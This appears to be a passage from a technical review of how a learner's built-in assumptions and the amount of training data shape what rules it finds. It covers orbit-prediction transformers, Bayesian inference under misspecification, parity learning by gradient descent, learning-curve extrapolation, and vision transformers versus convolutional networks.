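Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts planetary orbits had learned Newtonian mechanics. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network used for language models, on 10 million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in new orbits.

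A learner's inductive bias shows in how it extrapolates from a few examples, so they tested the network by training it further on many small artificial datasets. Each output in these datasets was a simple function of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. If the network had learned to track these quantities, it should have made similar predictions for states with similar values. Instead, it often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

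They then trained the model to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law its predictions followed. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. Three left out the distance between the planet and its sun. A comparison learner given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law on every sample.

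The comparison is not quite even, because the force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but the planet's positions reveal little about that mass. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit. Missing masses alone would not explain why the formula leaves out distance, however. A more general explanation is that the training task never required a force law. Kepler's description, in which planets follow ellipses at predictable speeds, gives the next position as well as Newton's does, so more orbits of the same kind would not distinguish between the two.

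Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. They trained a network on moves from a million games, then trained it further to reconstruct the board. It often reconstructed the wrong board, but one with the same legal next moves as the real board. To predict moves, it had only needed to tell boards apart when their legal moves differed.

A follow-up study, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), got a different result by changing the assumptions. The researchers noticed that the original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 numbered bins, each represented by a random list of numbers at the start of training. Neighbouring positions therefore began as unrelated symbols, and the trained network had recovered their order only roughly. In small experiments on sine waves, more data improved the recovered order, but ten times as many bins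 required about 14 times as much data to recover it equally well. With 7,000 bins, the gains slowed as the data grew.

Liu and colleagues then gave the network plain coordinates and varied how many past positions it could use. Newton's law needs only the last two. With two positions, they could read the force from the network's internal activity almost perfectly (R², the share of variation explained, was about 0.999). With 100, they could read the shape of the ellipse equally well, but the force less precisely (R² was about 0.9).

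The network with 100 positions also predicted orbits more accurately, so anyone choosing between the two by test error would have picked the one that fits ellipses. The evidence for the force law is indirect, though. Reading a quantity from a network's activity shows only that the information is present, and Liu and colleagues did not repeat the new-task test of whether the network uses it.

### When a Bayesian learner moves away from the answer

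A method of inference can lead to the wrong rule even when the data contain enough evidence for the right one. Under certain regularity conditions, a misspecified Bayesian learner converges to the closest available model. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, give a simple problem in which the posterior does not converge to that model.

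Each example starts with a fair coin toss. On heads, x is a random number between −1 and 1, and y is pure noise around 0. On tails, x and y are both exactly 0. The learner chooses among polynomials of degree 0 to 50 and assumes the noise has the same size at every x. The correct curve is the flat line y = 0, which is in the simplest class and has substantial prior probability. Half the points lie exactly on it. But as the sample grows, the posterior moves to polynomials of higher and higher degree, and its predictions are poor.

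A short calculation explains much of this. Let the noise on the heads points have variance 1. Since the tails points have none, the best single value for the learner is 1/2, and with that value it treats each noisy point as twice as informative as it really is. Suppose a rival curve differs from the flat line by m at a noisy point with output y. That point multiplies the rival's odds against the flat line by

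e^(2my − m²)

The logarithm of this factor averages −m², so the odds of a typical rival fall. But the factor averages e^(m²), which is more than 1, because an occasional large y in the rival's direction greatly raises its odds. If the learner had assumed the correct noise distribution, the average would be 1. A class with very many complicated curves will usually contain some whose odds have risen this way by chance, and those curves can end up with most of the posterior probability.

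The repair is the earlier remedy for overconfidence, which is to raise the likelihood to a power η below 1, called the learning rate. The average factor then becomes e^(ηm²(2η − 1)), which is at most 1 when η is 1/2 or less. In the polynomial example, Grünwald and van Ommen's method, SafeBayes, chose an η of about 0.4 and predicted well.

SafeBayes chooses η from the data. For each candidate value, it goes through the examples in order and scores how well a rule drawn at random from the current posterior would predict the next one. Scoring the average prediction of the whole posterior does not work, because many complicated curves that agree at x = 0 and scatter elsewhere can together model the uneven noise well, even though each is a poor estimate of the correct curve.

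Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiments used up to 50 or up to 100 separate input variables, of which four mattered. SafeBayes needed about twice as many examples as when the model was right, as expected if half of them are uninformative. Ordinary Bayesian inference recovered only with very large samples, and needed more examples with 100 variables than with 50. This trend suggests that it would never recover with unlimited variables, although they have not proved this. They designed the data to cause trouble, and say that further study is needed to determine whether real data behave this way.

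One warning sign is that the learner's preferred model keeps growing as examples accumulate. Another is that the learner's squared error on new data is larger than it predicted. The learner's probability score on new data is the wrong thing to check, because it can look excellent even when both signs are present.

Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed in 1986 that a Bayesian learner can fail even when its model is correct and its prior leaves every possibility open. In their example, someone measures a quantity with an instrument whose error pattern is unknown, except that errors of equal size in either direction are equally likely. The learner has one prior for the quantity and another for the error pattern. For some error patterns, its estimate keeps swinging between two wrong values, one on each side of the truth, however many measurements it receives.

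The problem is the prior for the error pattern. Every pattern it generates is a list of exact values, as if the instrument could be off by 1.37 or 2.04 but by nothing in between. Such lists can resemble any smooth pattern, but they give zero probability to almost all the errors that a smooth pattern produces. None of them is therefore close to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence, and Schwartz's condition fails. In effect, the learner estimates the quantity as though the errors followed its first guess at their pattern, however many measurements it has.

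Models with a fixed, finite number of adjustable values rarely have this problem. For richer models, one can generate artificial data from a known target and check that the learner recovers it, or run the learner with two quite different priors. If the two answers do not converge as the data grow, at least one of the priors is probably the cause.

### A rule that gradient descent cannot find

Most neural networks learn by gradient descent instead of computing a posterior, and gradient descent can fail to find a rule even when the data are sufficient to determine it. Parity functions are the standard example. A parity function takes d yes/no inputs and outputs 1 if an odd number of the inputs in a particular subset are "yes", and 0 otherwise.

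Few examples are needed to identify a parity. Write each input as 0 or 1, and let cⱼ be 1 if input j belongs to the hidden subset and 0 if it does not. Each example is then an equation for the c's, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. With three inputs, suppose the examples are 110 with output 1, 011 with output 1, and 111 with output 0. They give

c₁ + c₂ = 1

c₂ + c₃ = 1

c₁ + c₂ + c₃ = 0

The first and third equations give c₃ = 1, the second then gives c₂ = 0, and the first gives c₁ = 1. So the parity depends on inputs 1 and 3. With 100 inputs, 110 random examples determine the subset more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and a computer can solve the equations almost instantly.

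Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, studied a simple network trained by gradient descent with small random perturbations. A network with one layer of k + 1 units can compute a parity of k inputs exactly, but they proved that, from the usual random starting weights, the number of steps needed to make any real progress grows exponentially with k.

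This happens because gradient descent follows correlations, and parities produce almost none. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so a guess that includes 99 of the 100 relevant bits does no better than chance and gives the search no guidance towards the last one. Shoshani and Shamir proved that the squared correlation between the parity and the on/off pattern of a unit with random weights averages less than 6e^(−k/4). For k = 100, that is about 8 × 10⁻¹¹, so a typical correlation is at most about 0.00001. The random perturbations overwhelm such a weak signal, and the weights drift without approaching the right rule.

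The proof uses the exact average over all possible inputs, as though the learner had unlimited data, so more examples would not help. A real learner has a harder task because it must estimate this average from a sample. With m examples, the estimate has a random error of about 1/√m, so detecting a correlation of 0.00001 would take about 10 billion examples at each step.

A related limit applies to any method that uses only averages over the data, each measured to some accuracy τ. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that each measurement can test at most about 1/τ² parities. With 100 inputs there are about 10³⁰ parities, so at an accuracy of 0.001, finding an arbitrary one takes about 10²⁴ measurements. This argument shows only that some parities are hard for any given method. Shoshani and Shamir show that, for the networks they study, every large parity is hard, including the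 parity of all the inputs.

Small parities are easier to learn. According to *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), methods based on averages need a number of examples at least proportional to d^(k−1) to learn a parity of k inputs out of d. For 100 inputs, the table compares this number with the information needed to identify the subset.

| Inputs in the parity | Bits needed to name them | Examples for a method based on averages (order of magnitude) |
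|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 26 | 100 million |
| 10 | 44 | 10¹⁸ |

Collecting more data is a realistic fix in the first row but not in the last. The limit in the last row is computation, because a method that could test every subset would have enough data with a few dozen more examples than the number of bits in the second column.

The limit also depends on the network and its starting weights. Shoshani and Shamir note that earlier work constructed unusual networks that can learn any parity by gradient descent, because they are designed to carry out the equation-solving method. Larger networks can also need fewer examples. A weakness of equation-solving is that a few wrong labels make the equations contradict one another. Learning parities from noisy labels remains a standard test case for computationally hard problems.

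A flat learning curve doesn't prove that the search has failed. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) describes work in which gradient descent gradually strengthened the relevant inputs of a parity function during a long period with no visible improvement.

A shortcut can also hide a rule that gradient descent would normally find. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) studied a target that is the parity of two inputs. A third input matched the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. Every training step used fresh examples, so the network could not do well by memorising them.

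The network learned the third input first, and exponentially fast. Once it could use that input to classify most examples confidently, learning slowed, and the two-input rule stayed suppressed. If λ shrinks quickly enough as the number of inputs grows, the network's accuracy tends to 100 per cent on examples that agree with the shortcut and to zero on those that conflict with it. This happens even with enough examples to learn the two-input rule if the shortcut were absent. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that, with a constant share of conflicting examples, the network eventually learns the right rule but also keeps the shortcut.

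### Testing with a known answer

Someone who knows the right rule, or can write down a plausible candidate, can compare its fit to the training data with that of the rule the learner chose. If the learner has an explicit penalty or prior, they can also compare the two rules' total scores, which include that preference.

| What the comparison finds | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The right rule fits the training data no better than the learned one | The data do not separate them | Collect examples on which they disagree |
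| The right rule fits better but has a worse total score | The preference still outweighs the evidence | Collect more data of the same kind, or weaken the preference |
| The right rule has a better total score, but training did not reach it | The optimiser | Change the training method, the starting weights or the design |
| The right rule's posterior probability keeps falling as the sample grows | The inference, often because of a wrong noise model | Correct the noise model or lower the learning rate |

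When nobody knows the right rule, one can keep the real inputs, generate artificial labels from a rule of the suspected kind, and train as usual. If the learner fails to recover this planted rule even with far more artificial labels than the rule's complexity should require, the training method or the range of inputs is probably at fault. To find out which, one can start training from weights that already encode the planted rule. If the learner keeps the rule and its training error is lower than in the first run, the inputs were adequate and the optimiser had failed to find the rule.

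## Using learning curves to forecast what more data will do

When nobody has a candidate for the right rule, the main evidence about the value of more data is the learning curve, a plot of test error against the number of training examples. One can fit a formula to the curve measured on the available data and extrapolate to larger training sets. The forecast is much more reliable just beyond the measured sizes than far beyond them.

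People also use "learning curve" for a plot of error against training steps. Mohr and van Rijn (2022), in *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning*, distinguish this from a plot of error against the number of training examples, because a plot against steps shows how much a learner can get from a fixed set of examples, not what new examples would add.

### Measuring the curve

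The first step is to set aside a test set. The larger it is, the smaller the gains one can detect. A measured error rate of 11 per cent has a standard error of about 1 percentage point with 1,000 test examples and about 0.3 points with 10,000.

One then trains the learner on subsets of the remaining data, each containing the one before. This nesting reduces chance differences between sizes. The sizes should grow by a constant ratio, as in 1,000, 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000, where the smaller runs together process only about a third as many examples as the largest. The whole series needs repeating with different random subsets and starting weights. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) averaged 25 repeats at each size in *LCDB 1.1*, a database of learning curves.

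Any preprocessing, such as rescaling the inputs by their averages, should use only the examples in the current subset. Otherwise, the results for small subsets also depend on data outside them. When Yan and colleagues rescaled inputs using the whole dataset, between 8 and 15 per cent of the curves changed significantly for at least one subset size.

The learner's settings need retuning at every sample size, because the best values can depend strongly on the number of examples (Viering and Loog, 2021, *The Shape of Learning Curves*). *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (Ding, 2026) shows what can happen without retuning. In that study, 127 graduate students each ran the same protocol, with fixed settings, on three of 18 datasets. One method was lasso, a linear regression that penalises the absolute values of the weights. On small samples, its fixed penalty pushed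 every weight to zero, so its curve was flat at the error of always predicting the average. Ridge regression also fits a linear rule, but its typical error floor was less than half as high as lasso's, so the flat curve came from the penalty and not from the restriction to linear rules.

Plotting both axes on logarithmic scales turns a power law into a straight line and makes small gains at large sizes visible. It also helps to plot the training error, which usually rises with more examples while the test error falls. For models with far fewer parameters than examples, Viering and Loog cite a classical result about cross-entropy loss:

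test loss ≈ H₀ + d/(2n)

training loss ≈ H₀ − d/(2n)

where d is the number of parameters and H₀ is the lowest loss that any rule in the class can reach, including the part due to noise. The midpoint of the two losses therefore estimates H₀ from a single training size. If the training loss is 0.42 and the test loss 0.48, H₀ is about 0.45, and ten times the data would bring the test loss down only to about 0.453. This does not work for large networks that can memorise their training examples.

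### Fitting with and without a floor

The usual formula for the curve is

error(n) = c + a·n^(−b)

where c is the error that remains with unlimited data. One fits it twice, once with c free and once with c set to zero. Viering and Loog find that the version with a floor often fits best in the studies they review, but not always. In one study of decision trees, an exponential curve had the lowest error in 64 cases and this power law in only 13.

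Suppose two learners have the following test errors.

| Training examples | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 4,000 | 0.15 | 0.212 |
| 16,000 | 0.125 | 0.150 |
| 64,000 | 0.1125 | 0.106 |

Each time the data quadruple, A's gain halves, from 0.05 to 0.025 to 0.0125. If that continues, all the remaining gains add up to only 0.0125, so A's floor is 0.10. B's error shrinks by the same factor each time, about 0.71, which implies no floor. On logarithmic axes, B's curve is a straight line and A's bends. The formulas are

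A: 0.10 + 0.10·(1,000/n)^(1/2)

B: 0.30·(1,000/n)^(1/4)

A useful check is to fit both versions without the largest size and see which better predicts the error there. Fitted to A's first three errors, the version with a floor correctly predicts 0.1125 at 64,000 examples, while the version without one predicts 0.097. The choice matters more at larger sizes. At about a million examples, the versions fitted to all four points forecast errors for A of 0.103 with a floor and 0.073 without.

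The estimated floor is very sensitive to noise in the measurements. For three sizes in constant ratio with errors e₁, e₂ and e₃, the formula passes through all three points when

c = (e₁e₃ − e₂²) / (e₁ + e₃ − 2e₂)

A's first three errors give an estimate of 0.0025/0.025 = 0.10. A third measurement of 0.13 instead of 0.125 would have raised the estimate to 0.117, and 0.12 would have lowered it to 0.075.

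Forecasts from real data have the same weakness. The students in Ding's study produced 1,648 fitted curves, about 78 per cent of which followed the formula well. But even with the same protocol and random seed, their estimates of the exponent b for the same learner and dataset varied by about 14 per cent on average, because the protocol did not specify some details of preprocessing.

Ding also used the pooled fits to estimate how many rows of data each learner would need to reach an error of 0.15, where error is the chance that the learner ranks a random positive case below a random negative one. For predicting which customers would leave a phone company, boosted trees had an estimated error floor of 0.137 and would need about 16,500 rows, more than twice the 7,043 in the dataset. If the floor were 0.01 lower and the other fitted values stayed the same, they would need about 4,000 rows. If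 it were 0.01 higher, they would need about 540,000. For a linear model on a credit dataset of 1,000 rows, the estimate was 2.8 billion rows, which Ding treats as unattainable.

### Curves that cross

A and B have equal error when 0.10 + 0.10x² = 0.30x, where x = (1,000/n)^(1/4). The relevant solution is x = 0.382, which gives n of about 47,000. Anyone who stopped comparing them at 16,000 examples would choose A, because its error is 2.5 percentage points lower there. At a million examples, B's error is about half of A's. The crossing can be predicted from the shapes of the curves, because A's curve is already bending at 16,000 examples and B's isn't.

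Learning curves on real data often cross. *Tree Induction vs. Logistic Regression* (Perlich, Provost and Simonoff, 2003) compared decision trees with logistic regression on 36 datasets. The curves crossed on 15 of them, and one method led throughout on only 14. Logistic regression tended to win on small samples and trees on large ones, as one would expect if logistic regression's restriction to linear rules reduces variance but sets a minimum error that more data can't lower. On patent data, the trees took the lead only after more than 100,000 examples. Choosing the sample size for each dataset to favour trees gave them 22 wins, 13 ties and 1 loss on accuracy, while choosing it to favour logistic regression gave the trees 8 wins, 14 ties and 14 losses.

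The simpler model does not always do better on small samples. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) reports that, on a set of tissue images, the network DenseNet121 scored significantly higher than the smaller MobileNetV2 with 24 training examples and significantly lower with 240. Viering and Loog also cite a comparison in which the learning curves of logistic regression and naive Bayes, a simple probability model, crossed on 7 of 15 datasets.

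When learning curves cross, methods that save computation by dropping weak candidates early can discard the best learner. Yan and colleagues tested successive halving, which trains every candidate on a few examples, drops the worst and gives the rest more data. When the curves crossed often and the method started with 16 examples, it missed both the best learner and the runner-up about 80 per cent of the time. Starting with 59 examples made it more reliable.

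### Mistaking the cause of a flat curve

A slow power law can look like a floor. Suppose a learner's error is 0.30·(1,000/n)^0.1. Its error is 0.212 at 32,000 examples and 0.198 at 64,000, which looks nearly flat on ordinary axes, and halving the error would take 1,024 times as much data. A small measurement error can also produce a false floor. If someone measures the learner at 1,000, 8,000 and 64,000 examples and the last result comes out as 0.205 instead of 0.198, the three-point formula gives a floor of 0.12, although the true floor is zero. Collecting more data is a poor plan in either case, but a slow power law suggests that an assumption disfavours the target, while a true floor suggests that something excludes it.

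The opposite mistake is to miss a floor that exists. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a paper on high-energy physics (HEP), demonstrates this with an artificial problem. Small networks learned to imitate a fixed network from labels with added noise of variance 0.01, so no learner could get its loss below 0.01. Over a long range of training budgets, a power law without a floor fitted the results with no visible curvature. A fit could recover the floor, with an estimate of 0.0101, only when the loss was already close to 0.01. A straight line on logarithmic axes is therefore weak evidence that the improvement will continue far beyond the data.

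Even a correctly measured floor may not be caused by the learner's assumptions. Suppose B has the errors in the table, but 5 per cent of the yes/no test labels are wrong at random. Its measured error is then 0.05 + 0.9 times its true error, or 0.32, 0.241, 0.185 and 0.145, and the fitted floor is 0.05. As with statistical bias, the remedy is to estimate the label noise and subtract it. Missing information in the inputs also raises the floor. In the physics paper, networks classified particle jets from compressed descriptions, and richer descriptions lowered the loss that the networks could reach.

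Comparing several learners on the same test set helps separate these causes. Noisy labels and missing information limit every learner equally, so a real difference between two learners' error floors must come from the learners or their training.

### Curves that get worse

Extrapolation also assumes that error keeps falling. Yan and colleagues checked this for 265 datasets. On the 72 most carefully selected, about 14 per cent of curves were badly behaved, meaning that error rose with more data or that the gains grew instead of shrinking. Error rose significantly in about 11 per cent. Their test counted a curve as badly behaved only when the evidence was strong, but they did not tune the learners' settings, which might have fixed some of these curves.

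Across all 265 datasets, the rate varied widely by learner, from 1.9 per cent for boosted trees and 3.8 per cent for nearest neighbours to 28 per cent for a small neural network and 58 per cent for one type of support vector machine. Many of the neural network's peaks occurred because the software trained on small batches of examples, and at certain training sizes the last batch held only one or a few, which disrupted training. Putting the inputs on a common scale removed those peaks.

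Some peaks come from the statistics of the problem. Loog and Viering (2022), in *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior*, trace these to work from 1989 on a linear classifier whose error often peaked when the number of examples was close to the number of inputs. Ordinary least squares shows why. With 100 independent, normally distributed inputs and label noise of variance σ², noise adds an expected error of

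100σ²/(n − 101)

when n is above 101. That is about 11σ² with 110 examples, 1σ² with 200 and 0.1σ² with 1,000. With only 50 examples, a learner that picks the smallest weights that fit has about 1σ² of error from noise, though it also misses about half of the target. Near 100 examples, nearly all the weights' freedom goes into fitting the noise exactly. More data cures this kind of peak, and so, usually, does a well-chosen penalty on the weights.

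Loog and Viering call a learning curve "dipping" if it gets worse and never recovers. This can happen only if the hypothesis class excludes the target and training optimises something other than the error the curve measures. Suppose 45 per cent of inputs are x = −1 with the label "no", 45 per cent are x = 1 with the label "yes", and 10 per cent are x = 20 with the label "no". The learner codes yes as 1 and no as −1, fits a line by least squares, and answers yes wherever the line is above zero.

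The best rule of this kind predicts yes for every positive x and has an error of 10 per cent. With unlimited data, the points at x = 20 pull the line below zero at all three inputs, so the learner always predicts no and is wrong 45 per cent of the time. A sample of four examples misses x = 20 about two thirds of the time, and the average error is only about 25 per cent (if the learner fits a flat line when all its examples are the same). More data moves this learner towards the best line by squared error, which classifies badly. The remedy is to change what the training optimises or to allow a richer class of rules. Error can also rise with more data for decision trees. Loog and Viering describe a test on parity functions in which this happened to C4.5, which the researchers blamed on its greedy choice of one question at a time.

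### Untuned baselines

Poor tuning distorts a learning curve's shape and its rank against other curves. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained language models with randomly chosen settings and looked for a regular relation between loss and scale, with model size and data growing together. They could not find one with 4 or 16 random configurations at each scale. The relation was visible but imprecise with 64, and accurate only with 256.

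Small models were the hardest to tune. About 8 per cent of random configurations came close to the best loss for a model with 4 million parameters, compared with 28 per cent for one with 134 million. Trying four configurations therefore gives about a 28 per cent chance of finding a good one for the small model and a 73 per cent chance for the large one. The small model looks worse than it should, which makes the fitted curve too steep and the forecast too optimistic. An untuned baseline is at the same disadvantage when compared with a new design that its inventors have tuned carefully.

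Lourie and colleagues also used extrapolation to try to settle where a transformer's normalisation layers, which rescale its internal signals, should go. When they fitted a separate floor for each design, they forecast that placing the layers after each processing step would eventually perform better. When they fitted one floor for both, placing them before each step stayed ahead. Their estimates of the floor had varied wildly between samples, so they relied on the range they had measured, where placing the layers before each step performed better and was easier to tune.

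### Comparing families at their best allocation

Like a tree with a fixed number of leaves, a network of fixed size has a floor that falls only if the network grows. Suppose learner A in the table is such a network, and its error is

0.10/√s + 0.10·(1,000/n)^(1/2)

where s is its size relative to the original. With s = 1, this gives A's column in the table. A network four times as large has a floor of 0.05, and its curve crosses B's at about a million examples instead of 47,000. If the network grows in proportion to the data, its error is 0.20·(1,000/n)^(1/2), which is below B's at every size in the table. The original comparison would have led someone to blame A's built-in assumption for a limit set by its size.

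If training compute is proportional to network size s times the number of examples n, the original network trained on 64,000 examples has an error of 0.1125. With the same compute, a network eight times as large could train on 8,000 examples and reach 0.071, which is below B's 0.106. B may also have a better split between size and examples, and a fair comparison would include a search for it.

*How to scale your HEP ML models* sets out this procedure for networks that identify the particle behind a jet, the spray of particles that a collision produces. For each design and computing budget, one searches for the combination of model size, dataset size, network shape, learning rate and batch size with the lowest loss, then compares the designs' best losses at equal budgets. For the jet networks, the best model size and dataset size each grew roughly as the square root of the budget.

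The comparison has to cover large enough budgets. In the simplified problem with compressed jets, the same small network was the best choice at every budget that used fewer than about 100,000 jets. Matching the model size to the budget helped only above that threshold. For the full task, the threshold was a few hundred million jets.

The budget can be computing operations, processor time, energy or the number of distinct training examples, and two designs may rank differently depending on which budget is used. A built-in assumption that helps when data are scarce usually adds computation. If computing is limited and data are plentiful, a network with that assumption has to reach a lower error than a plainer network that uses the same computing to train on more examples. In the example with A, the lowest error achievable with unlimited examples and the original computing budget is 0.071. With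 only 64,000 examples but unlimited computing, enlarging the network could bring the error close to 0.0125.

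## Image and language models with weaker built-in assumptions and more data

Convolutional networks led image recognition for most of the 2010s. In 2020 researchers replaced convolution with a design that assumes much less about images, and it outperformed convolutional networks when trained on enough images. Later work with better training and stronger convolutional networks made the result less clear-cut. Language models offer a similar test because they have no built-in grammar and must learn any preference for grammatical rules from text.

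### What convolution and attention assume

A convolutional network's two assumptions, locality and shared filters, greatly reduce the number of weights it needs. A 3×3 filter has 27 weights for a colour image of any size, while a unit connected to every value in a 224×224 colour image would have 150,528.

The vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced, cuts the image into square patches and processes them as a language model processes words. With patches 16 pixels wide, a 224-pixel image becomes a sequence of 196 patches. In each self-attention layer, the network computes three lists of numbers for patch i, a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The layer's output for the patch is a weighted average of all the values,

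zᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ, with Aᵢⱼ proportional to e^(qᵢ·kⱼ/√D)

where D is the length of the query and key lists and the weights for each patch sum to one. Distance does not appear in the formula, so a patch can draw on the opposite corner of the image as easily as on its neighbour.

The network still has some built-in assumptions. Cutting the image into square patches treats nearby pixels as belonging together, and the other layers apply the same weights to every patch. The network also adds a learned list of numbers to each patch to mark its position, but at the start of training these lists do not show which patches are neighbours.

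According to *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), a thesis on efficient network design, Cordonnier and colleagues showed that a transformer with enough attention units, called heads, and a suitable position encoding can learn convolutional filters. A transformer can therefore use local, shared filters but does not have to, so it must learn from data the structure that convolution builds in.

### Pretraining on 1.3 million to 303 million images

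Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained transformers on three collections of labeled photographs. They then trained each network further on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, and measured its accuracy there.

| Pretraining images | Base, 86 million weights (%) | Large, 307 million (%) | Huge, 632 million (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 77.9 | 76.5 | not reported |
| 14 million | 84.0 | 85.2 | 85.1 |
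| 303 million | 84.2 | 87.1 | 88.0 |

With 1.3 million images, the Large network did worse than the Base one, and ResNets, the standard convolutional networks of the time, did better than both. The last twentyfold increase in data improved accuracy by only 0.2 points for the Base network but by 2 points for the Large one, as one would expect if the Base network was already near the lowest error possible at its size. With further refinements, the Huge network reached 88.6 per cent accuracy. The best comparable ResNet reached 87.5 per cent and took about four times as much computation to pretrain.

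The three collections differ in sources and categories as well as size, so the table is not strictly a learning curve. To vary size alone, Dosovitskiy and colleagues drew random subsets of 9, 30 and 90 million images from the largest collection. With 9 million images, a small transformer did much worse than a ResNet that needed similar computation to run, but with 90 million or more it did better. A larger pair gave the same result, so the curves crossed, as some did in the previous section. The researchers concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias".

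### Better training and stronger rivals

The subset experiment used the same settings at every size, with no extra regularisation on the smaller subsets, which puts the more flexible learner at a disadvantage when data are scarce. In *How to train your ViT?*, Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) measured how far better training could reduce the transformer's need for data. They tried 28 combinations of regularisation, including randomly switching off units and layers, and augmentation, which means training on distorted copies of images and on blends of two images and their labels.

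With the best combinations of these methods, transformers trained on 1.3 million images roughly matched the same networks trained without them on 13 million. With the methods and more computation, networks trained on the 13 million images matched or beat those that Dosovitskiy's group had trained on 303 million. The methods reduced the number of images needed to reach a given accuracy, but the computation needed stayed roughly the same.

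Augmentation adds an assumption through the data, as the rotated copies did in Wang's block-pushing task. In 2021, Touvron and colleagues used another method with DeiT, a transformer trained on the smaller collection that *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* also describes. By default, DeiT learned partly from the outputs of a trained convolutional network, so it probably picked up some of that network's inductive biases.

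Convolutional networks improved too. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) combined design choices that others had tested separately into ConvNeXt, a pure convolutional network that competed well with the leading transformers of the time. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues pointed out that many studies had compared transformers with the original ResNet, and that the strongest transformers had also been trained with far more computation. They pretrained NFNets, a convolutional family from 2021, on about 4 billion labeled images, tuning only simple settings such as the learning rate. The table compares their result with published transformer results, giving computing time in thousands of hours on one core of a TPU-v4, a Google AI chip.

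| Network | Type | Pretraining time (thousand core hours) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110 | 90.3 |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120 | 90.2 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130 | 90.3 |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280 | 90.45 |

The transformers' times are estimates by Smith and colleagues, who also note that NFNets run less efficiently on other chips. Wrong labels in ImageNet also make a tie near 90 per cent weaker evidence that the models are equally accurate. Dosovitskiy's best transformer agreed with 88.6 per cent of the original labels and 90.7 per cent of a corrected set, so some of its apparent errors come from the labels. Even so, the results give no sign that convolution's assumptions impose a minimum error that would show up after training on billions of images.

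### The comparison in 2025 and 2026

Transformers trained from scratch still need more data than convolutional networks. *A Comparative Study of Vision Transformers and CNNs for Few-Shot Rigid Transformation* (2025) summarises earlier work as showing that convolutional networks do better with little or no pretraining and that transformers commonly do better with enough data. *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) compares two versions of one object detector on aerial and satellite images, a convolutional one with 95 million weights and a transformer with 97 million. On one dataset the convolutional version scored 11 points higher on AP50, a standard measure of detection accuracy. It also led on a smaller dataset, and the gap narrowed on a larger one. This is a single pair of networks, but the pattern matches the 2020 experiments.

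The choice between convolutional networks and transformers seems to matter less than how they are trained. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026) describes a controlled comparison by Conwell and colleagues (2024) in which the two architectures, with matched training, predicted activity in the human visual system about equally well. The training objective and the images made more difference.

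The largest systems now use both designs. *DINOv3* (2025) reports leading results on many visual tasks from a network that learned without labels. According to *UltraBench 2* (2026), a comparison of image models on ultrasound scans, this network is a transformer with 7 billion weights, trained on 1.689 billion images from public Instagram posts. Smaller networks, some transformers and some ConvNeXts, were then trained to reproduce its internal descriptions of images. The ConvNeXts therefore learned from a transformer, the reverse of DeiT, where a transformer learned from a convolutional teacher. *Rethinking Feature Conditioning for Robust Forged Media Detection* (2026) explains that the convolutional versions are meant for phones and other small devices, where computing power is limited.

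### Whether data teach the missing assumption

A transformer that matches a convolutional network might have learned the same regularities or found another way to succeed. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that, after training, patches close together in the image had similar position embeddings, as did patches in the same row or column. Building in the two-dimensional layout from the start brought no benefit. In a test with five labeled images per category, accuracy was 61.4 per cent with no position information, 64.2 with plain learned embeddings and 64.0 with embeddings designed for a grid. Some attention heads in the early layers attended only to nearby patches, much as a convolutional filter does, while others attended across most of the image.

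Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measured translation symmetry directly. For a classifier, whose output should not change when the picture moves, their measure is

error = average over images of ‖(d/dt) f(x shifted by t)‖² at t = 0, divided by the number of outputs

An image classifier's sensitivity to shifts can be measured by the squared rate at which its outputs change as the image starts to slide sideways. A perfectly invariant classifier scores zero. Across 410 trained classifiers, including convolutional networks and transformers, more accurate networks had lower scores. Among networks of equal accuracy, the convolutional ones were not significantly more symmetric than the others, and many transformers were more symmetric than many convolutional networks.

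Convolutional networks do not fully satisfy their own assumption that shifting the input correspondingly shifts the output, partly because of aliasing, the effect that makes wagon wheels appear to turn backwards in films. If a pattern has 12 cycles across an image and a layer records only 16 evenly spaced points, the recorded values are those of a pattern with 4 cycles. When the true pattern moves slightly to the right, the recorded one moves three times as far to the left. Layers that shrink the image cause aliasing, as do the nonlinear steps between layers, which create detail too fine for the grid. Exact convolution guarantees the symmetry only for shifts by whole grid steps. Information that leaks in at image borders weakens the assumption further.

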